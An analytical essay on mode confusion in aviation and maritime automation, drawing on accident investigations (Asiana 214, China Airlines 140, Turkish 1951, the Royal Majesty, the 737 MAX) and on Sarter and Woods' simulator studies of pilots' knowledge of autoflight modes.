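Investigators asked other Asiana 777 instructors what would happen in a similar sequence. One correctly predicted that selecting flight level change would start a climb. But he thought that if a pilot then pulled the thrust levers back, the autothrottle would stay in SPD and advance them again when the pilot let go. Another did not know which mode would result. Two correctly said that the autothrottle would go to HOLD and stay there until the pilot selected a different pitch mode.

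Their knowledge of low-speed protection was just as uneven. Asiana's chief 777 pilot knew there was none in HOLD. He said this was in Boeing's operations manual but not in Asiana's training curriculum. Three instructors also answered correctly, but one had learned this only after the accident. A contract simulator instructor, who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006, said he had not known until Boeing updated the manual in 2012.

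While flying, one ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed in a similar situation three times. He warned his students about it, including the pilot flying on flight 214, and thought Boeing's manual should carry a more explicit warning. He called the behaviour an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the system to work that way. According to Cox, Asiana did not change its own manuals or ask Boeing for an explanation. The clearest evidence that warnings alone were inadequate is that the pilot flying had apparently received one.

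An FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 had the same misunderstanding in 2010. He was flying a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic, and was alarmed to see the speed fall while the aircraft was in flight level change and HOLD. He raised his concern within the FAA, and European regulators became concerned as well. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, described the case in a statement that partly dissented from the report. He wrote that Boeing added clearer guidance to its 787 manuals but did nothing for the 777. This is hard to reconcile with the simulator instructor's memory of a 2012 update to the 777 manual, unless that update was less explicit.

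Sumwalt also asked the head of 777 training at a very large airline how widely crews knew that the autothrottle would not activate automatically in this situation. FlightGlobal quotes the answer as "I don't think it was widely known at all". But AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) describes the problem as well known to 777 pilots, who call it the "FLCH trap".

These accounts can both be partly right, because some pilots may have had a name for the trap while others had never heard of it. None of this evidence comes from a survey, so it cannot establish what proportion of 777 pilots understood HOLD. It does show that the inexperienced trainee was not the only one who didn't understand it, since even instructors at the same airline gave incompatible answers.

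### What the NTSB, Asiana and Boeing concluded

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures by the crew, which Bramble said were in chronological order. The crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were late in starting a go-around.

The board then listed five contributing factors. The first was the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board said this made a mode error more likely. The others were nonstandard communication between the pilots, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

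The mode error is thus part of the probable cause, while the explanation for it is among the contributing factors. The companies disagreed mostly about that explanation, since both accepted that the crew had made serious errors.

Asiana acknowledged that its pilots were responsible for losing speed. But it also blamed what it considered inconsistent autothrottle logic and a low-speed alert that came too late, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). The airline argued that the autothrottle should have resumed maintaining the selected speed after the pilot's override.

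Both pilots' displays showed the word HOLD, so Asiana went too far when it said in its filing, according to KQED, that nothing had indicated that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining the speed. It would be fairer to say that the label does not show whether anything else is controlling speed. The crew had seen HOLD and FLCH SPD together earlier, when the autopilot was controlling the speed, and saw the same pair again when nothing was controlling it.

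The NTSB gave some support to the complaint about the alert. The alert's designers meant it to help crews avoid a stall in cruise, where there is more height for recovery. On this approach, it sounded when the crew had almost no chance of climbing away. The board said an alert for approaches might need to take account of altitude and engine response time as well as airspeed.

Boeing said that all the aircraft's systems had functioned as expected and "did not contribute to the accident", according to HeraldNet's *NTSB weighs Boeing’s role in 777 crash last year*. It argued that the crew could have avoided the crash by abandoning the landing, as Asiana's procedures required. When the NTSB named the autoflight system's complexity as a factor, Boeing rejected the finding. In a statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, it said that pilots had used the system for more than 200 million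 flight hours and 55 million safe landings, across several models.

That is good evidence that crews can normally use the system safely, but weaker evidence that they understand HOLD. A landing counts as safe if the pilot never relies on the autothrottle to maintain speed while it is in HOLD, or does so but notices the falling speed in time. The ground instructor's three encounters and the test pilot's 787 flight would therefore not have reduced Boeing's total. The system worked as designed, but that does not help Boeing's case either, because the NTSB criticized the complexity of the design and how poorly the documents explained it.

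WGBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports that Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, made the broader criticism that designers who try to compensate for unreliable people can create new kinds of error. Sumwalt emphasized that the pilot flying expected the autothrottle to do something Boeing had not designed it to do. He also said that the pilots' errors were not due to incompetence.

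### Mode confusion or a failure to watch the airspeed?

There is a strong case that the mode was secondary, because airspeed is one of the most basic things a pilot monitors, and a crew that watched it would have survived without understanding HOLD. The weather was clear and the runway was in view. The pilots had an airspeed display, a vertical path indicator and the lights beside the runway, and the thrust levers were visibly at idle. Cox thought the design exception was a real problem, but argued that the crew's first priority should have been to correct the speed and path, whatever the autothrottle was doing. He believed they would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust at 500 feet.

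The crew also had problems unrelated to HOLD. They were tired, and they had been too high for several minutes before the pilot flying selected flight level change. He had not adjusted the aircraft's trim to relieve the force needed on the control column. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed, so the extra force needed as the aircraft slowed was less noticeable. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they got little practice flying manually.

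Watching the airspeed would not have exposed the confusion straight away. For the first 42 seconds after the autothrottle entered HOLD, the aircraft was faster than the selected 137 knots. An autothrottle in SPD mode would also have kept the levers at or near idle for most of that time, so the speed and lever positions were consistent with what the pilots believed. Apart from the mode labels, nothing made the difference clear until the speed reached 137 knots and the autothrottle did not add thrust.

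The crew did look at the speed. The pilot monitoring called "speed" three seconds after the autothrottle changed to HOLD, and the pilot flying replied with the target of 137 knots. That exchange would have been enough if the autothrottle had been following the target.

The speed dropped below 137 knots at about 11:27:15, and the last realistic chance to go around came 24 seconds later. The pilot monitoring took about 17 of those seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Bramble attributed the delay largely to the pilots' mistaken belief that the autothrottle was controlling airspeed. He said that pilots under pressure attend to what they expect to need attention, and research shows that they monitor automated quantities less when their manual tasks become demanding. During the delay, the pilot monitoring was completing a checklist and the pilot flying was trying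 to slow his descent and stay on the path.

This reply convincingly explains why the crew were slow to look, but it does not show that mode confusion was the only cause. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and no one can calculate how much each contributed. At the 500-foot check, the high descent rate and low thrust already required a go-around, whether or not the crew understood the modes. Their decision to continue was common, however. The NTSB cited industry figures showing that pilots continue to a landing in about 97 per cent of unstable approaches.

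The pilot monitoring's delay is the hardest part to explain by mode confusion alone. At 200 feet he noticed that the speed was about 120 knots and suspected the autothrottle, but he took about 11 seconds to push the thrust levers forward. The NTSB attributed the late go-around to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion about roles. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting it.

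During that delay the pilot monitoring said "it's low", without saying whether he meant the speed or the height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane further. Raising the nose would have been a reasonable correction for a low path if the autothrottle had been adding thrust.

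## Other accidents and incidents with the same structure

HOLD was peculiar to one family of Boeing autothrottles, so Asiana 214 alone is weak evidence about automation in general. But crews of an Airbus, other Boeings and a cruise ship have also relied on equipment that was in a mode they had not noticed or did not understand. Useful points of comparison are what the automation was doing, what the crew believed, what the displays showed, and how long the crew had to find the mistake.

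### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer was flying by hand at about 1,070 feet when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. The lever is just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the knob. The thrust increased and the flight director changed to GO AROUND mode. The captain noticed within about five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it".

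Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, someone engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the commission could not establish who did it. Whoever it was may have wanted to get back to the glide path by selecting LAND mode. On this aircraft, however, the LAND button alone does not cancel GO AROUND. A pilot first has to select different lateral and vertical modes. The autopilots therefore went into GO AROUND too, and commanded a climb.

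The elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that the pilot moves with the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, which the autopilot tilts slowly to trim the aircraft. On the captain's instructions, the first officer pushed the wheel forward to descend. This overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabilizer, and the autopilot kept tilting the stabilizer the other way. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. At first the two surfaces largely cancelled each other out, and the aircraft began to descend as the pilots wanted.

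The first officer disconnected the autopilots after 31 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. He told the captain he still couldn't push the nose down. Eight seconds after the disconnection, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft was still climbing. He then tried to go around. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground about 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever.

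The captain had read the mode correctly and, while the autopilots were on, twice warned the first officer that the aircraft was in GO AROUND. The commission suggested three possible reasons why the captain still told the first officer to keep pushing: he did not know that the autopilots were on, he thought the first officer had since cancelled the mode, or he believed from flying Boeing 747s that a pilot could override the autopilot by hand. The A300's design could have encouraged the last belief, because it allows a pilot to help the autopilot with the control wheel while the autopilot is capturing the radio beams that lead to the runway. The manual contained a caution about doing this in GO AROUND, but the commission found the relevant descriptions hard to understand.

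Nothing alerted the crew directly to the position of the stabilizer. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed this among twelve causal factors. Another was that China Airlines had not yet installed a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed on the wheel in GO AROUND above 400 feet. Airbus had classed the modification as recommended rather than mandatory. The first officer was pushing at about 1,040 feet when the autopilots came on, so the modification would probably have stopped the stabilizer from moving far.

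### Turkish Airlines 1951: an autothrottle that landed too early

The automation at Nagoya worked as Airbus had designed it, but the trouble on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 began with a faulty instrument. The Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet, and the system accepted the reading as valid. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, while the autopilot in use took it from the right one (Dutch Safety Board, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009*, 2010). As a result, the autopilot was flying an approach from 2,000 feet while the autothrottle was responding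 to a height below ground.

A 737 autothrottle normally closes the throttles just before touchdown, in a mode called "retard flare". The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet and flaps at 15 or more, among other conditions. The crew had set flaps 15, and when they selected vertical speed mode to descend from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle went into retard flare and reduced the engines to idle. Both pilots' displays showed RETARD instead of the usual MCP SPD, the label for the mode that holds the selected speed.

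Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in that it had to catch the glide path from above, losing height and speed together, so idle thrust looked right at the time. The board counted about 100 seconds between the aircraft leaving 2,000 feet and the stall warning, and judged the loss of speed and height normal for roughly the first 75. After that, the pilots would have had to notice that the thrust was not increasing when it should. Asiana 214 had a similar period, in which the speed and lever positions fitted what the crew believed.

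The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and 107 knots, the stick shaker vibrated the control columns to warn of a stall. By then the frame around the speed reading was flashing amber, and the nose was unusually high. The crew were finishing the landing checklist late. The captain was also instructing the first officer, and the safety pilot, who was there to catch what the other two missed, was passing a message to the cabin. The airline's rules had required the crew to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished their preparations and the engines were still at idle.

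When the warning came, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, and the captain took control. The autothrottle, still in retard flare, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the aircraft. The pilots in Amsterdam seem to have expected the levers to stay where they put them, whereas the pilot flying on Asiana 214 had wrongly expected the autothrottle to take over again after he moved the levers.

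The crew knew something was wrong with the altimeter. When false landing gear warnings sounded, the captain said "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot also mentioned the failure later. But no manual or course explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The documentation implied that the right altimeter would supply the height when the right autopilot was selected. The board called the result an "automation surprise". In the function described earlier, the crew had information about x, the aircraft's condition, but Boeing had not given them the part of f that connected that condition to the throttles.

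The pilots did not know about this link, which explains why they did not expect the thrust to stay at idle. It does not fully explain why three pilots missed the falling airspeed, and the board said the reason was unclear. The encyclopedia article *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 New York Times investigation, which claimed that the Dutch investigators had excluded or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. Their published report does criticise Boeing for failing to warn pilots, so the claim mainly concerns how they weighed design against pilot error, and it gives no reason to doubt the recorded times.

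### Altitude hold before take-off

An aircraft can also be in the wrong mode before it leaves the ground. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the flight director normally starts in take-off/go-around mode (TO/GA), which displays guidance to pitch up after lift-off. The FAA bulletin *Autopilot Flight Director System* (May 2022) describes how it can start in altitude hold instead. On a 777, this happens if a pilot switches the flight director on while the altitude window is set to within 20 feet of the altitude on the display. The window might be set this way if the previous crew left the airport's elevation in it. Pressing the altitude hold switch by mistake has the same effect.

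Altitude hold is then hard to remove. The TO/GA switch changes the pitch mode only once the aircraft is airborne, so on the ground the pilots have to turn both flight directors off and on again. If they miss the label ALT and take off, the flight director shows a nose-down command just after lift-off. A pilot who follows it makes a mode error, because following the flight director would be right in TO/GA mode.

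The FAA described two recent flights on which the crews had not noticed that the mode was active before take-off. One aircraft climbed unusually slowly. The other descended slightly, and its ground proximity system gave a "Don't Sink" caution. Both crews recovered by pressing TO/GA. The agency did not consider the problem unsafe enough to require a change to the aircraft. It noted that Boeing's manual described how altitude hold latches and how the switch behaves, but not this scenario, which some pilots might not know about.

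An Emirates 777 flight from Dubai to Washington on the night of 19 December 2021, with 372 people on board, may have been another case, or one of the two that the FAA left unnamed. According to the Air Accident Investigation Sector's preliminary report, *Shallow Initial Climb After Take-off* (2022), the commander said she had found the altitude window at 0000 feet before departure and changed it to 4,000. After lift-off she followed the flight director, but the aircraft never climbed faster than about 800 feet per minute. Thirty-two seconds after lift-off, a pilot pressed the take-off/go-around switch, and the flight director then indicated a climb. The aircraft had meanwhile exceeded the speed limit for its flaps.

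All of this is consistent with the flight director having been in altitude hold. The mode labels changed to TOGA when the pilot pressed the switch, which implies that at least one of them had been different before. If the flight director was in altitude hold, the commander's change to 4,000 feet would have corrected the target altitude but left the mode unchanged. Emirates evidently had the same explanation in mind. AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Dec 20th 2021, overran runway on departure* reproduces a notice from eight days later, in which the airline told crews not to leave the airport's elevation in the altitude window after landing. But the preliminary report does not name altitude hold as the cause, and the cockpit voice recording had been overwritten, so this explanation is probable but unproven.

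### Royal Majesty: a day and a half on the wrong track

The aircraft crews had at most a couple of minutes to notice that they were flying in the wrong mode, but the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 33 hours to notice a similar problem. On 10 June 1995, on the way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

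According to the NTSB, the ship's GPS receiver lost the satellite signal about 52 minutes after departure because its antenna cable had come apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind, current or waves. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the marking. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix, while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

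The ship drifted off course too slowly for anyone to feel, moving seventeen miles in about 33 hours. That is roughly half a nautical mile per hour, or a course error of only about two degrees at the ship's speed of 14 knots.

The receiver did display the change. According to the NTSB, the letters SOL on its screen indicated that the satellite position was invalid or unavailable. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* adds that a brief alarm had sounded and a small "DR" appeared, but it is a less dependable source, since it also wrongly describes the ship as lost. Tugs refloated it the next day. The larger displays were misleading. The radar's map overlay used the same false position, so when the master checked it that evening, it showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

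The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) shows how the officers interpreted other evidence to fit what they expected. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 he saw a radar target in the expected place and took it for the buoy, although glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The master asked about the buoy three times but never asked whether anyone had seen it. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout finally reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer again took no action.

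The bridge had a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and was still working. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off track at 17:00.

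The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. The case is a good example of mode confusion, because the officers were wrong about which mode the receiver was in. They had also left the autopilot to correct for wind and current, without knowing that it no longer could.

### The 737 MAX: a function without a label

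The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents are harder to classify. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down if a sensor measured a high angle between the wings and the oncoming air. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up. The crew at Nagoya had also worked against the automation, but with the directions reversed.

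Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the annunciator did not show when it was active. The Lion Air pilots therefore had a false picture of the aircraft's behaviour, which fits the broad definition of mode confusion used here. MCAS also behaved like a mode, because it came on by itself under certain conditions and changed what the aircraft did. On this view, the accident is an extreme case in which the designers had hidden both the mode and the rule for entering it.

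The argument against calling the Lion Air accident mode confusion is that operators can only be confused about a mode they could have known about. The pilots did not mistake one setting for another or forget what a label meant. Before the accidents, Boeing believed pilots did not need to know about MCAS because a failure would look like a runaway stabilizer, and they already had a procedure for that, which was to switch off the electric trim. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before the accident and landed safely. But MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed against it and started again a few seconds later, so it did not look much like a fault that runs continuously. The crew also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings.

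The Ethiopian accident is the stronger objection. Boeing and the FAA had told pilots after the Lion Air crash about the repeated nose-down trim and how to stop it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed, so they switched the electric trim back on. They seem to have understood much of what was happening and still couldn't control the aircraft. The problem on Ethiopian 302 was mainly a faulty sensor driving a powerful control. Lion Air 610 is a borderline case, because pilots had not been told about the automation.

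### What bad outcomes can and cannot show

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often mode confusion occurs or how dangerous it usually is. Estimating the danger would also require counting the flights on which a crew was confused but had no accident or incident.

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists incidents alongside accidents, and several of the incidents closely resemble accidents. In Moscow in 1991, three years before Nagoya, an Interflug crew in an Airbus A310 also pushed against an autopilot that was going around. The aircraft went badly out of trim and pitched violently up and down, but the crew regained control. Pushing on the controls could disconnect the autopilot in the mode that followed go-around, and it did. The mistake that probably caused the crash of Air Inter 148 also had precedents. An A320 crew approaching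 Gatwick in 1988 wanted a three-degree path but were in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short. Near San Diego in 1990, another A320 pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error after descending too low.

These pairs suggest that the same confusion can end in a scare or a crash, depending on the height, the terrain and when someone notices. They also show that there were warnings, but only some were reported. Two Turkish Airlines crews had experienced comparable altimeter problems shortly before the Amsterdam accident and had not reported them, because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground. The Dutch Safety Board found that none of the 550 reports cockpit crews sent to the airline's flight safety department in 2008 mentioned the altimeters or an early RETARD. At other airlines too, recorded flight data contained several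 times as many false readings as pilots had reported. Confusion is even less likely to be reported when pilots are not aware of it, a difficulty noted in the FAA's 1996 review of cockpit automation, which Gawron quotes.

Boeing's safety board had considered two flights in 2004 on which retard flare activated at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded, partly from simulator tests, that pilots had enough warning to step in. That was evidently true for most crews, but the accident showed that the warning did not reliably protect a distracted crew.

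A single accident can disprove the claim that something is always enough to prevent accidents, and these cases provide several counterexamples. In Amsterdam and on the Royal Majesty, the crews were confused about the mode even though the display labeled it. The captain at Nagoya read the label correctly but still could not prevent the crash, and the Royal Majesty's officers did not discover their error in the 33 hours they had.

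### Faulty inputs and normal working

The cases differ most clearly in whether anything had broken. On the Turkish aircraft and the Royal Majesty, a device failed and the equipment that depended on it kept treating its data as valid. Better checking between the devices could have prevented both accidents without any change in what the crews knew. At Nagoya, on Asiana 214 and in the take-offs that the FAA described, the equipment worked as designed. A more reliable sensor would not have helped in those cases, so the remedy has to be a change in the logic, the displays or the training.

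The cases also differ in how soon the automation departed from what the crew expected. At Nagoya the pilots felt the resistance within seconds and fought it, so an explanation of what the automation was doing would have helped them more than an alarm. In Amsterdam and at sea, the automation did what the crews expected for most of the time available, so they had no reason to look for an explanation, and an alert about the mode itself would have been more useful.

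In the table, the answers about what the crews believed are the least certain, particularly for Nagoya, Amsterdam and Lion Air, where the pilots died and investigators had to infer their beliefs from recordings.

| Case | What the automation was doing | What the crew believed | What was displayed | How long they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | Trimming nose-up for a go-around | That pushing the wheel would bring the aircraft down | GO AROUND; no direct alert about the stabilizer | 31 seconds with the autopilots on; 100 from lever to impact |
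| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Holding idle thrust, as if for touchdown | That the autothrottle would hold the selected speed | RETARD; later a flashing speed frame | About 100 seconds to the stall warning, the last 24 below the selected speed |
| 777 and 787 take-offs, including probably Dubai 2021 | Guiding the pilot to hold altitude | That the flight director was commanding a normal climb | ALT, from before take-off | From the latching of the mode until take-off; at Dubai, 32 seconds from lift-off to the switch press |
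| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Steering by dead reckoning | That the position came from satellites | SOL, and reportedly a small DR; a map showing the ship on track | About 33 hours |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 (disputed) | Repeatedly trimming nose-down | Unknown, but the manuals did not mention the function | No label for MCAS; a false stall warning | Several minutes |

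## What pilots know about modes and what they look at

An accident report can show what one crew missed, but not whether other pilots would have missed it too. To find out, Sarter and Woods had working airline pilots fly the same simulated flight, which included events designed to expose gaps in their knowledge of the automation. Later researchers added eye trackers to tell whether pilots who missed a mode change had failed to look at the mode label or had looked and not understood it.

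### Collecting the surprises

Sarter and Woods chose the planted events from their own earlier fieldwork. They had sent a questionnaire to 887 of one airline's Boeing 737-300 pilots, asking them to describe surprises and modes they did not understand, and 135 replied. They had also watched ten crews training for the aircraft.

The modes that steer the aircraft vertically along a programmed route caused the most trouble. Pilots sent in 38 reports about the logic of these modes, and in 25 of them the underlying problem was that the pilot could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. The most common was a reversion from vertical speed mode to level change (the 737's counterpart of flight level change), which happened when a steep climb or descent took the speed out of its permitted range.

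In one report, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the displayed start of descent, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit.

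Reports like this one are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how many pilots share a misunderstanding, because 85 per cent of those asked did not reply and pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have not discovered. The experiment avoided this problem by putting every pilot in the same situations.

### Aborting a take-off at 40 knots

Twenty pilots took part. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of cockpit. The other six were just finishing their training for it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a part-task trainer, a stationary simulator with all the relevant instruments that allows everything except flying by hand below 1,000 feet. An instructor played both the other pilot and the controller. An observer sat behind them, noting what the pilot did and introducing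 failures. The experimenters tested the pilots partly through events and partly by asking questions during quiet moments.

Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power, and the annunciator shows N1, the name for the fan speed it is aiming at. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD, after which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle.

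Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realized that they had left it out. The other 13 are the 65 per cent who, according to Sarter and Woods, did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off. The remaining four pilots gave the right response, disconnecting the autothrottle at once, and three of them could explain why. The fourth believed this was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

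The majority's procedure would have worked at 70 knots, but at 40 it is a mode error because it suits THR HOLD and the autothrottle is still in N1. This misunderstanding is the reverse of the one on Asiana 214, where the pilot flying wrongly expected the autothrottle to take over again.

The main weakness of this result is that the pilots only described what they would do and did not have to do it. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that anyone would think of this without expecting the levers to move, but a pilot whose hand was still on them might feel them start forward. The sample is also small. Even if the 20 pilots had been chosen at random, the true share with this gap could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, and they were in fact volunteers recruited through one airline. Even 43 per cent would be a high share of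 pilots to lack knowledge they need in an emergency.

### Routine tasks and unusual ones

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the common tasks, such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. More than 14 had difficulty with each of seven less common ones.

| Question | Correct answer | Pilots who gave it, of 20 | Most common error or gap |
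|---|---|---|---|
| How do you abort a take-off at 40 knots? | Disconnect the autothrottle as well as pulling the levers back | 4 | Leaving the autothrottle connected (16, before the prompt) |
| Which autothrottle labels will appear during take-off? | N1, then THR HOLD | 5 | Naming only one of them (12) |
| When does go-around mode become available on an approach? | Below 2,000 feet above the ground, with the autothrottle armed | 5 | Knowing that it depends on height, but not which height (8) |
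| How do you leave approach mode once it has captured both radio beams? | Press the go-around switches, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a radio | 3 knew all three ways | Not knowing any way to do it (7); the most common wrong method was pressing the approach button again (6) |

Another of the seven was the loss of the radio beam that gives the descent path. The experimenters switched it off at about 3,000 feet. The display indicated the failure by removing the path marker and the flight director's bars. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Just over half could then say what the failure would lead to, and 15 per cent knew how the consequences differ below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13 pilots but not 20, so the experimenters apparently did not question everyone.

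Experience in airline service made a large difference to only three of the tasks. One was predicting that vertical speed mode would revert to level change in too steep a climb. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could do this, but none of the six new ones could. Experienced pilots were also less likely to forget to engage a mode after typing in a new target. Only two of the 14 forgot, once each, while five of the six new pilots forgot a total of nine times. The layout may have contributed, because pilots type route targets on a keyboard but engage the modes that use them on a separate panel.

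Sarter and Woods' figures do not support their conclusion that the newly trained pilots tended to choose the highest level of automation whatever the circumstances. Five of the six did use the flight management system to intercept a course shortly after take-off, when nearly all the experienced pilots used the quicker mode control panel. But all six used the panel for a speed-restricted climb, and five used it for an unplanned descent from cruise, where most of the experienced pilots preferred the flight management system.

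### Wrong models, quiet displays and inert knowledge

Sarter and Woods attribute most of the difficulties to gaps in pilots' mental models and to displays that made the automation's activity hard to follow. These problems make each other worse, because a pilot with a faulty model does not know which label to look for, and a display with little explanation leaves the pilot no way to correct the model, even after years of flying.

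Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, reviewed the whole series of studies and added a third factor. They argue that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. They also found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, such as when it flies past the point where it should have started down or through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

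It also means that pilots can correct the flight path without learning the rule that upset it. When the automation becomes too complicated, they can drop back to a simpler mode they know well. This is sensible, but it keeps the gap in their knowledge hidden. One participant in the 737 experiment said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods took such remarks, together with the number of errors, as a sign that pilots overestimate how well they understand the system. In surveys, fewer pilots had admitted to not understanding some of its modes than the experiment would suggest. But this comparison is loose because the experimenters had picked situations they already knew caused trouble, so even pilots who judged their general understanding correctly were likely to make many errors.

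The three pilots who corrected themselves about the autothrottle had a different problem. In the debriefing they could describe its modes during take-off, but they had not used this knowledge when they planned how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when they are needed. All three pilots would presumably have passed a written test on the autothrottle. However, they were asked directly about disconnecting it, which is a strong hint, so some of them may have partly worked out the answer on the spot. Three people are also too few to show how common the problem is, but their cases do show that a pilot who can answer correctly in an examination may still respond incorrectly on the runway.

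The experiment could not show how much of the trouble came from the pilots' mental models and how much from the displays, because every pilot used the same cockpit and none was tested with a better display.

### Why the exceptions disappear

Pilots could describe the autothrottle's usual behaviour but forget what it does below 64 knots. Denis Javaux, a human factors researcher at the University of Liège, developed an explanation for this pattern. In *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions*, Javaux and Sherry (1999) accept that training and cockpit displays leave things out, but they argue that ordinary memory also degrades pilots' knowledge. Pilots forget conditions they seldom use and merge similar rules into a simpler one.

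The 737's altitude hold button shows how this could work. The complete rule has an exception:

- If the pilot presses the button and approach mode has not captured both radio beams, altitude hold engages.
- If the pilot presses the button and approach mode has captured both beams, nothing changes.

The exception exists because an aircraft in the second condition is usually close to the ground, where an accidental mode change would be dangerous. In the function m′ = f(m, u, x), the effect of input u depends on the current mode m.

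A pilot rarely needs to level off after capturing the beams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she presses the button 500 times and meets the exception once. The short rule "press the button and the aircraft holds its altitude" is right the other 499 times. Each success strengthens her belief in the short rule, and none reminds her of the exception. The button also works in all the other vertical modes she uses, so it is natural to assume that it works in approach mode too.

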